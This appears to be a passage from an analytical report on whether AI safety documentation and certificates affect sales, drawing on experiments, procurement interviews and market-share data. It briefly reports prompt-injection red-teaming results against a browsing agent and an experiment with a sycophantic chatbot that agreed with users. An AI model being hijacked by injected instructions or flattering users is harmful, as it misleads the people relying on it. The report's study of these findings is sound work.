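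The surveys may also be missing the people who choose AI tools. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), written for Menlo, estimates that 27% of spending on AI applications begins with individual users instead of a central purchasing team, compared with 7% for traditional software. An employee who starts using a coding tool this way is unlikely to have compared prompt injection results first.

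Even if documentation builds trust, the extra trust may not raise the price buyers will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to AI, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for a service at all. Among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict how much. This is consistent with buyers needing some trust before they will pay anything, but not paying more for extra trust. However, the question was about trust in AI generally, not about any developer's documents.

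### Experiments with certificates and labels

An experiment can avoid vague wording because the researcher controls what each person reads. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people online to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an advisor invest. One group got an AI advisor with no information about quality checks. A second got the same advisor with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organization best known for inspecting cars, and a third got it with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences. A fourth group got a human advisor.

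| Advisor | Average investment | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | €51,673 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | 3.06 |
| AI, mathematically verified | €56,020 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | 3.27 |

The differences between the three AI advisors were not statistically significant for either measure. People who read about the mathematical proof felt they understood the advisor better, but this did not make them trust it more. Tausch and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such advisors called certification very important when looking for one. This contrast illustrates why stated preferences need to be checked against choices.

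I don't think the study shows that certificates are worthless. Investments varied so much from person to person that, with about 130 people in each group, the researchers would probably have missed any difference smaller than about €11,000. People with the verified advisor invested €4,300 more than those with the undocumented one, an 8% increase that would be valuable to a real bank. The data fit anything from a loss of about €3,000 to a gain of about €12,000. The descriptions also carried a disclaimer, which told people who saw the TÜV certificate that it did not ensure that the advisor worked correctly. This may have cancelled some of the effect. Participants also weren't risking their own money.

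Other trust experiments have similarly mixed results. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change how people judged particular driving scenarios, but the word alone made them expect the technology to be easier to use and see it as more benevolent.

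*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews earlier work on AI labels, proposes one explanation for the mixed results. Labels may help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and do little at either extreme. If so, a little-known startup could gain more from a certificate than Anthropic or Google could. This would fit the evidence from hospital report cards, where only surprising scores affected patients' choices.

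Frank disclosure can also put people off. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw a label disclosing this tendency, and others saw one disclosing its effects. Both labels made people trust the chatbot less and say they were less likely to return to it. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference.

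The labels made people slightly less keen to return to the chatbot. If you picked one person who saw the plainer of the two labels and one who saw no label, the first would be the keener to return about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The labels also had little effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice, so the developer would have lost some users' willingness to return without protecting users much. A business buyer might react differently to a candid system card, especially if it compares the card with a rival's that doesn't cover the same subject.

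### A label people would pay for

The most encouraging experiment for advocates of documentation is about privacy. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people a simulated shopping task with real payoffs. Participants could use a personalized AI assistant, which earned them more at first but required personal data. If the data leaked, a seller's algorithm would offer them a worse deal later. A neutral version imposed the same cost through a lottery, so any difference between the versions had to come from the leak itself, not the money.

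About half of the participants who knew that the chance of a leak was 30% used the assistant, much the same as in the neutral version. Others knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, and the threat of a leak made them significantly less likely to use the assistant than the lottery did.

This is some of the best evidence that detail itself can help a seller. Although a 30% chance of a leak is terrible, participants tolerated it better when they were given the exact number. By analogy, a deployer might be more comfortable with Anthropic's 12.80% attack success rate than with a statement that attacks sometimes succeed. The analogy is weakened by the fact that participants had every reason to believe the experimenter's 30%, whereas a buyer has to take the developer's word for most figures in a system card.

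The researchers then offered a label that would reveal whether a future AI system handled data safely. Participants stated the most they would pay, and a random draw set the actual price, so they had no reason to misstate what the label was worth to them. On average, they bid more than the label could be expected to save them.

Unlike the label in the experiment, which was always accurate, real labels are often wrong. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found discrepancies between apps' Apple privacy labels and their actual practices. They also cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a small premium for a more private option. People seem to value reliable information when they are given it in a simple form and the stakes are clear. A 200-page system card written by the seller meets few of those conditions.

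### Adding model cards to real models

The experiment closest to this question is in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

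They uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022:

| Batch | Models | Change in downloads with new cards | 95% confidence interval | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| 2 | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | No significant change |

The 29% increase comes only from the smaller batch of models, and the larger batch showed no benefit over the comparison models. A simple average across all 42 models gives an increase of about 12%, but weighting the batches by precision lowers it to about 3%, because the larger batch's estimate is much more precise.

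I'm not convinced by Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The second batch went up in the week of November 14, so its three weeks also included Thanksgiving, which fell on November 24 that year. The comparison models went through the same holiday. Their other explanation, that the samples were small, is more plausible. With 16 models, one or two that happened to catch on that month could account for much of the increase.

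The experiment also compared having a reasonable card with having almost none, so it doesn't show whether a developer should write 200 pages instead of 40. The new cards covered much more than safety, and people downloading a free model may just have valued the clearer instructions.

Liang and colleagues called for larger randomized studies, but later work has mostly looked for correlations. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) examined the 15,000 most popular models and found that better-documented ones tended to be more popular, but left open whether documentation was the cause. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 features of 66,909 models. The median model card was 451 words long for the most-downloaded tenth and 234 words for the bottom 80%. Card length was also the most useful feature for predicting popularity.

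This is compatible with Chae and colleagues' finding of almost no relationship between downloads and the depth of a card's governance content, because the two studies measured different things. In Wu and colleagues' study, the features associated with popularity included code examples and links to GitHub and research papers, which help people use a model. None of the 31 features was about safety, and whether a developer reported test results in the model's metadata made a negligible difference. Together, the studies suggest that downloaders like helpful cards and may be indifferent to the safety sections.

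Popularity could also lead to better documentation, because a developer with a popular model has more users asking questions and more reason to write a proper model card. Well-known companies tend to have both the staff to document a model and the reputation to attract downloads.

Downloaders also may not check what they read. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) tested 500 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and found that about 88% of the developers overstated performance in their model cards. More popular models did not necessarily perform better. If users often fail to choose the better model on a task they can test in an afternoon, they are unlikely to reward a more rigorous section on rare failures. A participant interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people would read a whole card in advance "when they're actually on the job".

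### How large a study would have to be

Suppose a researcher shows one group of buyers a product with a thin system card and another group the same product with a thorough one, and about half of the first group choose it. The number of buyers needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the share who choose the product and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

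| Difference in the share choosing the product | Buyers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |

If a16z had split its 100 executives into two groups for such a test, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more. With 500 people, the minimum would be about 12 points. A system card alone would probably have a smaller effect than either.

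Yet much smaller effects would matter commercially. A rise from 50% to 51% is 2% more customers, which would more than cover the most expensive delay in the earlier break-even table. The cheapest delay there needed only 0.1% more sales, and detecting an increase that small would take nearly 16 million buyers in each group. So a null result from a study of a few hundred people is very weak evidence about whether documentation pays, and a large positive result from a study that size is quite likely to be an overestimate.

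A conjoint study would be more efficient. In such a study, each person chooses repeatedly between invented products whose price, performance and documentation the researcher varies. If 500 buyers each made 12 choices between a product with a thorough card and one with a thin card, the researcher could detect a preference if they chose the thorough card about 52% of the time instead of 50%. The preference would have to be a little stronger in practice, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The buyers would also be spending imaginary money, and seeing "safety documentation" 12 times would draw more of their attention to it than they might give it at work.

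Developers could run a more realistic test by showing half the visitors to a product page a short card and the other half a full one, then counting who subscribes. But few visitors to a web page buy anything. If 2% of them normally subscribe, detecting a rise to 2.04% would take about 1.9 million visitors in each group. A large developer might manage that for individual subscriptions, but not for its biggest contracts, because there are far too few of them.

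## Interviews and document reviews: how buyers use the documents

Interviews with people who write and receive safety documents suggest that a document mostly helps a vendor start a discussion, that few buyers can judge a detailed one, and that busy reviewers prefer an auditor's certificate. Interviews can explain how a document might affect a sale, but not how often it does or how much money is at stake.

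### The GovAI FactSheet

The most thorough study, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that want to sell AI to American state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, wrote the form and keeps a searchable registry of completed copies.

The coalition treats the FactSheet largely as an entry requirement. Vendors have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to member agencies, and the coalition mainly checks whether the answers are complete, not whether they are accurate or technically sound. Any extra reward for detail would have to come from the individual agencies.

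Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people for about 20 hours in total. Nine worked for vendors and ten for public agencies, in jobs ranging from chief executive to procurement specialist. The researchers also scored 39 completed FactSheets using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. A 1 meant little or no relevant information, a 2 partial disclosure and a 3 substantive disclosure. Two researchers scored each form separately and then settled their disagreements. The scores measured how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true.

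Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as saying that a dataset was "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those referred to some way of measuring performance.

No FactSheet got the top score for performance. One vendor wrote that its chatbot's precision was 79.5% against a target of 90%. This was unusually frank, but it scored only a 2 because the vendor didn't explain how it got the result. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a public dataset, so an agency couldn't fairly compare the products' figures.

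Vendors probably described their products' intended uses well because those descriptions also serve as advertising. The vendors that left out their results evidently didn't expect the omission to hurt them much.

### Three uses for one form

The interviews help explain the scores. Kuehnert and colleagues found that people wanted the FactSheet to do three different jobs.

Many vendors used the form to promote their products. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw its product, which makes sense when the form goes into a public registry that agencies browse. Asked about performance, some vendors gave business results, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. Some buyers wanted this kind of answer. A finance specialist at a small city told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the city's problem.

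Other agency staff wanted to use the form as a quality check. They asked where the training data came from, whether the system might treat women and people of color unfairly, and whether it would go on learning from the city's data. Most of the vendors also supported stricter evaluation, often because they thought it would distinguish their products from competitors'. But both agencies and vendors doubted that agencies had the expertise to interpret very detailed answers, and few FactSheets contained enough information to interpret.

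Third, agencies used the documents to start a relationship with the vendor. A privacy specialist at a city described a vendor that answered candidly because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. The answer was imperfect, and the two sides worked on the problem together. An agency can also follow up on vague answers. If a vendor writes that people review the system's output for bias, the agency can ask who they are and what they check.

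Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that starting a relationship is the most realistic of the three. In TechBetter's *New research*, their co-author Ravit Dotan, who runs an AI ethics business, suggests that vendors give answers informative enough to show they could hold a serious conversation later, because that "could get you meetings and demos". This is a prediction, and the study didn't count meetings. If Dotan is right, detail helps until an agency wants to talk, and after that the vendor can disclose more in private.

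### Why vendors hold back

Competition was the first of two main reasons vendors gave for saying little. Public records laws can force an agency to release what a vendor sends it, and one vendor warned that the information "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". None of these vendors employed more than 200 people, and the researchers found that firms without large legal teams worried most about public records.

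The second was that vendors often didn't have the information. Many build their products on a model from a larger developer and can't find out what data that developer used or how it licensed the data.

This gap could give frontier developers a commercial reason to write better documentation. A company that builds a permit-checking tool on an OpenAI model can describe that model only as well as OpenAI's documents allow. If agencies rewarded good answers, the company would have some reason to choose a developer whose system card supplied them. But Kuehnert and colleagues don't report any vendor choosing a model for this reason. Several interviewees wanted the form simplified instead, for example with standard entries for common models, since "everyone is using GPT". A standard entry would save every vendor the same work, so it would give none of them an advantage.

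### "The more you share"

The most direct support for the idea that buyers reward vendors more for disclosing more comes from a vendor who told the researchers that "the more you share" with state and local governments, "the better opportunity you'll have". Several other vendors linked openness to long-term business.

This deserves some weight because the vendor was describing experience with real customers. But judging by the study's list of participants, the vendor is a one-person company that sells an AI governance platform. Its customers presumably care about governance more than most buyers do, and its owner benefits if others come to care too. The same vendor gave the warning about competitors reading public records, so it saw a drawback to sharing despite its enthusiasm.

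Sellers can also be wrong about what wins them business. A 2025 survey of local government technology purchasing by techUK, the UK technology trade association, found that suppliers thought their reputation and references gave them an advantage, while buyers rarely checked references or awarded marks for them. Vendors may overrate their documents in the same way.

Nine vendors are also too few to show how common the experience is. If "several" means three, and the nine had been a random sample, the true share of vendors who link openness to more business could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. But the sample wasn't random. Kuehnert and colleagues recruited people already active in the coalition, and describe them as relatively motivated. The interviews also don't measure how much extra business the openness brought in.

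In their interview guide, the researchers asked about rewards, including faster contract processing, preferred listings in the registry and a graded system in which better FactSheets would earn higher badges with greater benefits. They also asked agencies whether FactSheets speed up or slow down their reviews. The paper reports no case of a faster review or of a contract won or lost because of a FactSheet, and it advises the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone.

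A researcher could learn more by matching the FactSheet scores to public records of which vendors won contracts. But there are only 39 forms, so the researcher could distinguish only a very strong relationship from chance.

### Buyers who can't use a model card

British evidence suggests that many buyers don't ask for detailed documents. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) summarizes a half-day workshop for vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. It reports that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement professionals don't know how to interpret them. Participants also thought that most vendors disclosed too little and that buyers lacked the leverage or knowledge to demand more.

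Buyers may read more documents than they request, because anyone can download a frontier developer's system card without asking. But a buyer who can't interpret a model card of a few pages will probably get even less from a 200-page system card.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, held two workshops with 23 vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. According to the DRCF's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems*, some procurement teams were still asking vendors, "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" Vendors also complained that standard questionnaires were full of questions irrelevant to their products.

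Some participants told the DRCF that competitors picked whichever performance measure made their product look best, or tested it under easy conditions. An age-checking system, for instance, will do well on photographs taken in perfect light. Buyers who can't tell an easy test from a hard one will tend to choose the product with the higher score, which puts vendors that run harder tests at a disadvantage. Vendors also told the regulators that they had little incentive to pay for independent testing unless someone required it.

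Buyers at the same workshops did say more detail on performance would help them. They seem to want information they can compare, which current documents rarely provide.

From January 2025, a US rule required certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its training data, known risks and test results. In October 2026 the federal health IT office scrapped the rule, partly because clinicians rarely opened these model cards while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that doctors on shift were never the main readers. People who commented on the proposal had argued that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams.

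Both sides could be right, because a document can matter to a sale even if only three people at the hospital read it, as long as they can block the purchase. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026, and after that hospitals will get the 31 items only if they ask for them. If many hospitals write the items into their contracts, that will be much better evidence of demand than any of the comments.

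### A security review, step by step

In large companies, the people who can block a purchase often work in security or risk management. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (Thota and Dulam, 2026) proposes a procedure for banks and insurers to review suppliers of online software. It isn't a study of what companies do, but its main steps are familiar. The paper doesn't discuss system cards, so the last column below suggests where one could matter if the product were an AI agent.

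| Step | What happens | What a system card could change |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The department that wants the product describes the data involved and how hard the vendor would be to replace. The company assigns one of five risk tiers. | Very little, because the tier depends mostly on the buyer's plans |
| Questionnaire | The vendor answers questions about security, privacy, disaster recovery, insurance and finances. | The vendor has answers ready if the buyer asks how the model behaves |
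| Certificates | Reviewers read SOC 2 and ISO documents and summaries of penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack the vendor's systems. | Reviewers also see how the model itself stands up to attack |
| Risk rating | Reviewers rate the vendor's security from low to critical risk and separately rate its ability to recover from an outage. | Good or bad test results could move the rating |
| Contract terms | Reviewers list clauses the contract must include, such as deadlines for reporting incidents and a right to audit. | The buyer can insist on particular safeguards |
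| Approval | The risk team accepts or rejects the risk. The company can't sign until it accepts. | The team might approve some uses and refuse others |
| Setup | After signing, security staff check how the company has configured the product. | Staff learn which settings make attacks less likely to succeed |

The card could therefore matter at several steps, but only if a reviewer looks for it. Thota and Dulam list SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates, penetration test summaries and completed questionnaires as primary evidence, but not model cards or system cards.

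An article in the trade publication VentureBeat shows how a determined reviewer could use a system card. It examines Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. Professional attackers tried prompt injections against the model in 129 web browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attempts succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. Anthropic's own browser products include the safeguards, but a company that builds its own agent on the bare model doesn't get them.

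A bank that read this might approve Anthropic's browser product but forbid its developers from building a browsing agent unless they added their own filter. The detail would be very valuable to the bank, but it is less clear whether it would help Anthropic, because the bank might buy less than it had planned.

Anthropic's rivals published less. OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 in a test of the model's connections to other software. Google claimed better resistance in its launch materials but gave no number. OpenAI's score can't be compared directly with Anthropic's results, because OpenAI tested known attacks, while Anthropic's attackers adapted their methods to the model. A hurried buyer might miss this difference, read OpenAI's score as a 3.7% failure rate and conclude that Anthropic's model was more than eight times as easy to hijack.

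VentureBeat warns against this comparison and calls Anthropic's figure the only solid one. But the article's title leads with the agent being hijacked 31% of the time, and publicity like that can make a sales team prefer a vaguer card.

The article advises buyers to treat a missing figure as a sign that no one ran the test, and to require in their tenders that the vendor has faced both an adaptive attacker and outside testers. If enough buyers did this, developers would start to lose sales when they left results out, as Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts. VentureBeat doesn't name a buyer who has done it.

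### Why reviewers lean on certificates

Certificates have a much clearer effect on reviews. American universities document this well because many publish their purchasing rules. Many use the HECVAT, a shared questionnaire that EDUCAUSE, a higher education association, helps maintain and that fills a full workbook with questions about a vendor's security. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* tells vendors that most colleges will accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report as a thorough review by an objective auditor, and that sales literature is no substitute.

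San José State University's published rule requires a vendor to supply only one document for data that needs a review. The list of accepted documents includes a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate, a federal cloud security authorization and a completed questionnaire. The vendor gets no extra credit for a second document, so the rule is only an entry requirement.

Reviewers describe the same habit. In the email *Re: HECVAT - Vendor Refusal*, Townsend (2021), then interim chief information officer at Wheaton College in Illinois, wrote that the college accepted an audited SOC 2 report in place of the questionnaire if the report showed no significant shortcomings. Schreiber (2021), a security practitioner, went further in *Re: HECVAT help*, saying they would always ask for the SOC 2 report first and would see its absence as "a red flag" about how mature the vendor's security was.

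An outside auditor has already done the checking, over about 12 months by Schreiber's account, so the reviewer needs to look only for exceptions and can defend the decision later by pointing to the auditor. With a system card, the reviewer would have to judge whether 0.5% is a good result, whether the test was hard enough and whether the developer has left anything out. Imperial College London found a similar motive among British defence and security bodies, which wanted third-party assurance of AI partly because they lacked the staff and resources to test suppliers' claims themselves.

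But a SOC 2 report is about data security and shows little about how a model behaves. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies also used SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a rough guide to vendors' general practices, and that no comparable certificates existed for a model's behavior or bias. Participants in techUK's workshop wanted to fill the gap with certificates for individual products instead of whole companies. (Some newer schemes, such as AIUC-1, do try to cover the behavior of AI agents, and insurers have taken an interest in them.)

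Even a good certificate can't show whether the customer is using the product safely. Thota and Dulam describe a 2024 data theft in which criminals used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of Ticketmaster and more than 165 other customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company. Investigators found no flaw in Snowflake's platform. The affected customers hadn't turned on multi-factor authentication, which no audit of Snowflake's own controls would have fixed. The difference between 31.5% and 0.5% in Anthropic's system card also depends on how the customer sets up the product, so here the card gives a buyer information that a certificate doesn't.

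A certificate for model behavior would probably increase sales more than a longer system card, because reviewers already know how to use certificates. It might also reduce the reward for detail, because a review team that can file a certificate doesn't need to open the card. The quality of the certificate would then matter a great deal, and Sanchez-Graells worries in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* that the AI industry would largely write the standards used to judge it.

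### Faster reviews and lost deals

Some buyers say the right document can save time. In a document request that someone posted on the support forum of WinSCP, a file transfer program, an unnamed buyer told vendors that it preferred a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate because "it may expedite the review process". This evidence is first-hand, unlike Kairinos's claim that AI governance shortens sales cycles, which came from a company that sells AI monitoring. But the buyer was referring to security reports and certificates, not detailed AI safety documentation, and said only that they might speed up the review.

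Better documents may save a vendor only a little time. According to Montclair State University's *Vendor Risk Review (HECVAT/VPAT)*, a review takes 5 to 10 business days once the vendor has sent everything in, and staff can't sign a contract or start a pilot until it ends. If a perfect document eliminated the review, a vendor with a $100,000 annual contract would start earning at most two weeks sooner, which is worth about $3,800. A bank's review may take much longer, and a vendor could lose more time gathering its paperwork than waiting for a decision. At Kean University, staff who want a product have to get the documents from the vendor themselves, so a vendor that posts them online saves those staff some work.

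Losing the sale would cost the vendor the whole $100,000, so passing the review matters far more than passing it quickly. The review rules also leave room for exceptions. Montclair State University reviews even large, well-known vendors and can reject a product, approve it with conditions or ask for more information. But if a vendor refuses to fill in the questionnaire, the university tells staff to work with its security office to resolve the issue. Townsend was replying to a discussion about a vendor that had refused, and suggested a way to go ahead with the purchase.

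None of these universities lists a system card among the documents it will accept, so a developer without a SOC 2 report would still have to complete the questionnaire, however good its card. A developer with a SOC 2 report could often skip the questionnaire, even if its card was poor.

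## Comparing developers: sales and staff

University purchasing rules give system cards no credit. Sales show no consistent link with openness either, though the most open developers should tend to sell the most if other buyers favored disclosure. Anthropic scores fairly well on openness and sells extremely well, IBM scores twice as high and has a tiny share of the market, and xAI scores very badly but is gaining business customers quickly. Safety seems to matter to some AI researchers when they choose an employer, but there is little sign that system cards are the reason.

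### Transparency scores and market shares

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, including how much information they share. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

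The last column below comes from Menlo Ventures' latest market report, *2026* (2026). The report estimates how much businesses spend on API access, which lets their own software use a model.

| Developer | Transparency index (out of 100) | Safety index (out of 4.3) | Safety index grade for information sharing | Share of business spending on API access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded | Not graded | Part of the last 5% |
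| Writer | 72 | Not graded | Not graded | Part of the last 5% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Not graded | Not graded | Part of the last 5% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | B+ | 55% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | B- | 9% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | B- | 31% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | D- | Part of the last 5% |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | D+ | Part of the last 5% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | D- | Part of the last 5% |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | D | Part of the last 5% |

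(The transparency scores for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Writer follow from the averages that Wan and colleagues report and the companies' changes since 2024.)

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 95% of the spending, and they rank in the same order on the safety index as in Menlo's estimates. Two rankings of three companies would match by chance one time in six, so this is only weak support for the argument. Google ranks above OpenAI on the transparency index, although OpenAI sells more than three times as much.

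The pattern also depends on whose market shares one uses, because Menlo and a16z each give first place to the developer they invested in. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* gives the shares that the 100 executives surveyed by a16z expected for 2026. Two other sources have no declared stake in either developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat.

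| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Spending on API access | 40% | 27% | 21% | Anthropic |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Spending on API access | 55% | 31% | 9% | Anthropic |
| The Decoder, January 2026 | Spending on models that large companies expected for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | OpenAI |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Ramp customers that pay the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given | None declared |
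| Marshall, August 2026 | Main platform for building AI agents | 11% | 33% | 24% | None declared |

Across these three developers, the correlation between transparency scores and market share is about +0.5 with Menlo's 2026 shares and about −0.9 with the shares that a16z's executives expected. Neither figure means much with so few companies, but a reader could find a positive or a negative correlation by choosing which investor's data to use. Wang and colleagues excluded AI coding startups, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

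### High scores and small sales

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, and IBM discloses six items that no other company does. But Menlo didn't name IBM even among the smaller providers in its 2025 estimates, so transparency is not enough to win a large share of this market.

IBM's low sales are weak evidence that transparency doesn't help at all, since IBM might sell even less if it disclosed less. Its models aren't at the frontier. IBM also releases their weights, so customers can run them without paying IBM for access. Menlo estimates that open models account for 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending.

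There is some evidence on the other side. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 on the transparency index, while the other nine average 29. Perhaps business customers ask for more information, as the argument predicts. Smaller companies may also use openness to make up for being less well known. Amazon, which is already well known, scores only 39.

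The index isn't mainly about safety either. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the gap between business-focused companies and the rest is especially wide for a model's inputs, such as training data and computing power, where business-focused companies earn about five times as many points. A bank worried about copyright lawsuits might value that information without caring how the model responds to jailbreaks.

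Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all rank in the middle of the index, roughly as one would expect if documentation were an entry requirement.

Developers' behavior also suggests that they don't expect a higher transparency score to bring in customers. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a transparency report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers gathered its information themselves, which may have lowered its score. By Menlo's estimates, Anthropic's market share rose from 24% to 40% that year.

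Changes over time are more informative than a single ranking, because many differences between companies stay fixed. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the safety index, Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Google's at C, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. Menlo estimates that over roughly the same period, Anthropic gained 15 points of market share, Google lost 12 and OpenAI gained 4. Market share therefore shifted considerably with little change in the grades, and OpenAI gained share even though its grade fell.

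xAI is an even clearer exception. Its grade fell from D to F, and the Future of Life Institute listed no progress highlights for it. But in October 2026, the share of Ramp's customers that paid the company, by then called SpaceXAI, rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Kharazian calls it the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data and credits its coding product and a popular agent. Growth from such a small base is easier, but weak documentation evidently didn't prevent it.

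### Why businesses chose Anthropic

Anthropic is the strongest evidence that customers reward detailed safety documentation. It publishes some of the longest system cards in the industry, has the highest safety grade, and has grown faster with business customers than expected. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on API access was 12% in 2023. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and eight of the ten largest American companies are customers, according to the Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

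The main rival explanation is that businesses chose Anthropic for coding. Tully and colleagues date the breakthrough to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, after which Anthropic led the coding rankings almost continuously for 18 months. They estimated that by late 2025 Anthropic had 54% of the market for coding models, against 21% for OpenAI. Business spending on AI coding has since grown greatly, to $34 billion in 2026 by Menlo's estimate, and $24 billion of that goes to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Ramp's records, engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

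Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives said its models had improved quickly, while OpenAI led in general chatbots, searching company knowledge and customer support. If system cards were winning Anthropic its customers, it should do about equally well across these uses, because a card covers a model whatever the customer uses it for.

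In customer support, a model's mistakes reach the public, as happened at Air Canada, so buyers have an especially good reason to read about safety. Yet Anthropic's documentation hadn't given it the lead in that market. OpenAI's early start may be part of the reason, because companies tend to keep a tool that works.

Consumers respond to Anthropic very differently from businesses. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. The difference may arise because only businesses read system cards, or because businesses buy far more coding tools than consumers do.

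Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 also fits the coding explanation better, since the company was still publishing very long cards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, a security issue of the kind business buyers most often have in mind.

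Price and sales tactics also matter. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers care about the cost of a finished task, which depends on how often the model fails, rather than the price per token. This reliability is related to safety, but customers can measure it in a trial without reading a system card. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a list price of $25 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, so Anthropic wasn't charging an obvious premium for better documentation. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic was strict about discounts once customers had used up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI an opportunity to compete.

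Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, notes that businesses rarely replace a core coding tool, so some of Anthropic's current sales reflect decisions customers made a year or two ago. Comparing this year's documentation with this year's market share may miss any effect documentation had on those earlier decisions.

### What the share prospectus says

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, in October 2026. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in an S-1, so it deserves more trust than an interview.

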